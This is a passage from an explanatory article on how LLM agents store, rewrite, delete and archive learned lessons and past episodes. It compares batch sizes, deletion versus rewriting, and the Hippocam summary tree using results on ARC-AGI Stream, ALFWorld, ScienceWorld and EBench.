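A system can also reduce the damage from rewriting by rewriting less often. Suppose the kitchen robot waits until it has several heating episodes before writing a lesson. It may then be able to compare the lasagne in the microwave with the soup on the stove and see which condition matters. If it has kept the episodes, it can still consult them while it waits.

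Larger batches did help on the ARC-AGI Stream puzzles. Under Force, final accuracy was highest with 32 puzzles per update. Under Auto, the model chose to consolidate 46% of the puzzles into lessons with batches of 32 and 18.5% with batches of eight. Zhang, Lin and colleagues think the model could sort puzzles into the right families more easily when it had more to compare.

Another possible reason is that the model had fewer chances to damage its memory. With batches of 32, it updated its memory only about 13 times over 400 puzzles, instead of 400 times. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could show the model 32 puzzles at a time but have it update its memory as often as before. Even the best result from larger batches was well below the 76.6% that the agent scored with stored solutions.

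When Jayaram and colleagues asked reasoning models to consolidate hundreds of lessons in one call, the models reached their output limits and returned incomplete files. The team solved this by dividing the lessons into smaller groups, merging each group, and then merging the results until nothing more changed.

### Deleting lessons instead of editing them

A model can correct a memory by deleting a bad lesson instead of rewording it. In the puzzle experiments, banning rewrites while still allowing deletions produced a large gain over the default. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also compared a model that could only add lessons with one that could add and delete them, under both Force and Auto, with one and eight puzzles per update. The version with deletion ended 4 to 14 points higher in all four cases. Each score appears to come from a single run on 50 puzzles, so the smaller gains are uncertain,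 but it is encouraging that all four comparisons favored deletion.

Deleting episodes is riskier. On ALFWorld, the researchers also let a model choose which trajectories to keep. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent completed 91.1% of chores when it had every trajectory, 81.9% when the model chose in stages, and 82.7% when the model chose all at once. The agent also completed 82.7% with a fixed sample of 32 trajectories, so the model's choices had no obvious advantage over an arbitrary selection. With GPT-5-mini, choosing all at once lowered the score from 81.9% to 62.5%.

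These results suggest treating lessons and episodes differently. A model that deletes a sound lesson can write it again from the episodes, but it can't recover the evidence if it deletes the episodes themselves. Moving old episodes to an archive that the agent doesn't normally read would keep the prompt short without losing that evidence.

### Rewriting that keeps the originals

Hippocam, the system in *Use and Disuse*, combines repeated rewriting with a permanent record. When it replaces a stretch of its history with a summary, it stores the original messages under the summary. Later it may combine that summary with others into an even shorter one, so the history becomes a tree with the most general text at the top. The agent reads the top level and can use a recall tool to open any summary and see the messages it replaced. It continues down the tree until it has enough detail for its current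 task.

Hippocam and ACE both completed 97.8% of ALFWorld chores, but on ScienceWorld Hippocam scored 81.9% and ACE scored 91.9%. These results don't show that the tree makes an agent better at learning tasks, though it does make it possible to recover from mistakes in the summaries.

The agent also needs some sign that a lesson is incomplete before it will check the original episode. "Move food to a ceramic dish before heating it" seems complete, so the kitchen robot would have no particular reason to open the lasagne episode behind the lesson. If the robot used the dish on the stove, it would have a reason to check only after the dish had cracked.

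Rewriting all the lessons can work well if the rewriting stops early. Yao and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra rewrite all its lessons about a robot task after each training episode, within a limit of 32 kilobytes. On EBench, a set of 26 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, the success rate rose from 46.7% without lessons to 81.7% with them. On the tasks that required the most precision, it rose from 11.3% to 82.5%. Storing past camera images in memory as well gave a similar success rate but used more tokens.

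The conditions were much more favourable than in the experiments where memories eroded. Each memory covered a single task and went through at most 15 rewrites, whereas the ALFWorld memory that filled up with desk-lamp advice covered six types of chore and went through 200. Training ended early if the robot succeeded three times in a row, and the memory then stayed fixed for the test. The model also received the true outcome of every training episode, and it kept examples of earlier commands and their results alongside its advice.
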